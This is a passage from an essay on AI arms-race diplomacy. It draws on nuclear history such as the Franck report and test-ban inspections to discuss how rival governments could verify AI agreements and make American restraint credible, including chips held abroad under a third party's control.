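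Information that reassures a rival can also help it. An inspector who learns enough to rule out cheating may also learn how a company trains its models. Daley argues that in AI, solving one part of this problem makes another part worse. If inspectors see less, more doubt remains, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. With better analysis of the records, inspectors would catch more cheating but also uncover more secrets.

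No technology will remove all doubt, so governments will have to decide how much they can accept. Daley notes that in the 1963 dispute over inspections, neither side's proposed number of inspections came from a seismologist. The two governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

Anyone can see when a company releases an AI model to the public, just as other countries could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Training a model inside a data center is harder to detect, like testing underground. A treaty against releasing certain models would be fairly easy to check, but it would allow governments and companies to keep building stronger ones for their own use.

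Daley's agreement also depends on both sides expecting any lead to be temporary. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has no reason to warn its rivals. The short gaps between AI models are encouraging because they suggest that leads don't last. But Patell and Guest point out that a small lead could grow if AI systems speed up AI research. Premise 2 may therefore depend more on whether the country in front expects to stay there than on how frightened leaders are.

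### Displaying restraint

Franck's committee wanted the United States to show that it had the bomb but had not used it in war. People who remember the proposed explosion in the desert tend to forget this restraint, which was meant to make other governments trust an American offer to give the bomb up.

Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it held Mythos Preview back from the public. But because it shared the model with selected partners and spoke of keeping a decisive lead, the Chinese government could easily have seen an American monopoly rather than restraint. The 1952 proposal not to test the hydrogen bomb as long as the Soviets didn't either would also be hard to copy for AI. The United States could have detected a Soviet test, but a rival could break a promise not to train a larger AI model without anyone abroad noticing.

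Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a government expecting such a threat might attack first. Their idea of restraint is weaker than Franck's, because the United States would keep its powerful AI and promise only not to use it this way. They don't assume that AI will make such domination possible, since the fear of it could be enough to start a war.

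They see two main reasons for rivals to doubt the promise. The United States might behave well now because other countries can still punish it, but might stop caring what they think once AI has made it much stronger. Its leaders might also be replaced, or change their minds when they have more power. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, which shows how quickly a new president can reverse American policy.

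A common way to make a promise believable is to accept a loss that only a sincere government would accept. Patell and Guest think this works badly here. In an example with invented numbers, the United States would lose 10 from a rival's attack, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 by later using AI to dominate its rivals.

| | Restrained government | Aggressive government |
| --- | --- | --- |
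| Gain from avoiding an attack | 10 | 10 |
| Later gain from dominating rivals | 0 | 50 |
| Most it would pay now to seem restrained | 10 | 60 |

An aggressive government would make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so rivals can't tell the two apart by their sacrifices. Franck's demonstration had the same problem: showing the bomb in a desert would have reduced the United States' lead, but a government that planned to threaten the Soviet Union later might have accepted that loss too. The offer to give up the weapon under international inspection was therefore essential, because a government that went through with it could no longer carry out the threat.

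Money that the United States would lose only if it broke its promise would work better. Patell and Guest discuss leaving valuable assets with a third party. In the example, a deposit of more than 50 would remove the incentive to dominate. But if AI made the economy so much larger that domination was worth 500, a deposit of that size would no longer be enough. They suggest keeping many of America's AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A sufficiently powerful United States might take them back by force, although it would have to deal with its rival and the host at the same time.

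A more direct approach would be to build AI that can't or won't help dominate other countries. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think this would be a useful signal but far from a guarantee. Developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, and ordinary scientific research by AI could lead to new weapons even if the AI refused to use them. Rivals would also have to believe that the models they knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. Checking for secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States, which is at least as intrusive as the inspections in Daley's agreement.

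Some attempts to show restraint could also make rivals more afraid. For example, Congress could demand more oversight of secret weapons developed with AI. That might reassure China about how the United States would use them, but it might also convince China that such weapons were close. Franck's proposal had the same drawback, since the United States could not get credit for holding back a bomb without revealing that it had one.

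Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme situations. In practice, other governments would probably be unsure whether AI could give anyone such power, whether the United States was about to get it and whether it would use it against them. Several imperfect measures together might then be enough to keep them from attacking. Rivals who expect to catch up also don't need reassurance that lasts forever. If they are really only a few months behind, they may accept a promise they wouldn't trust for ten years.
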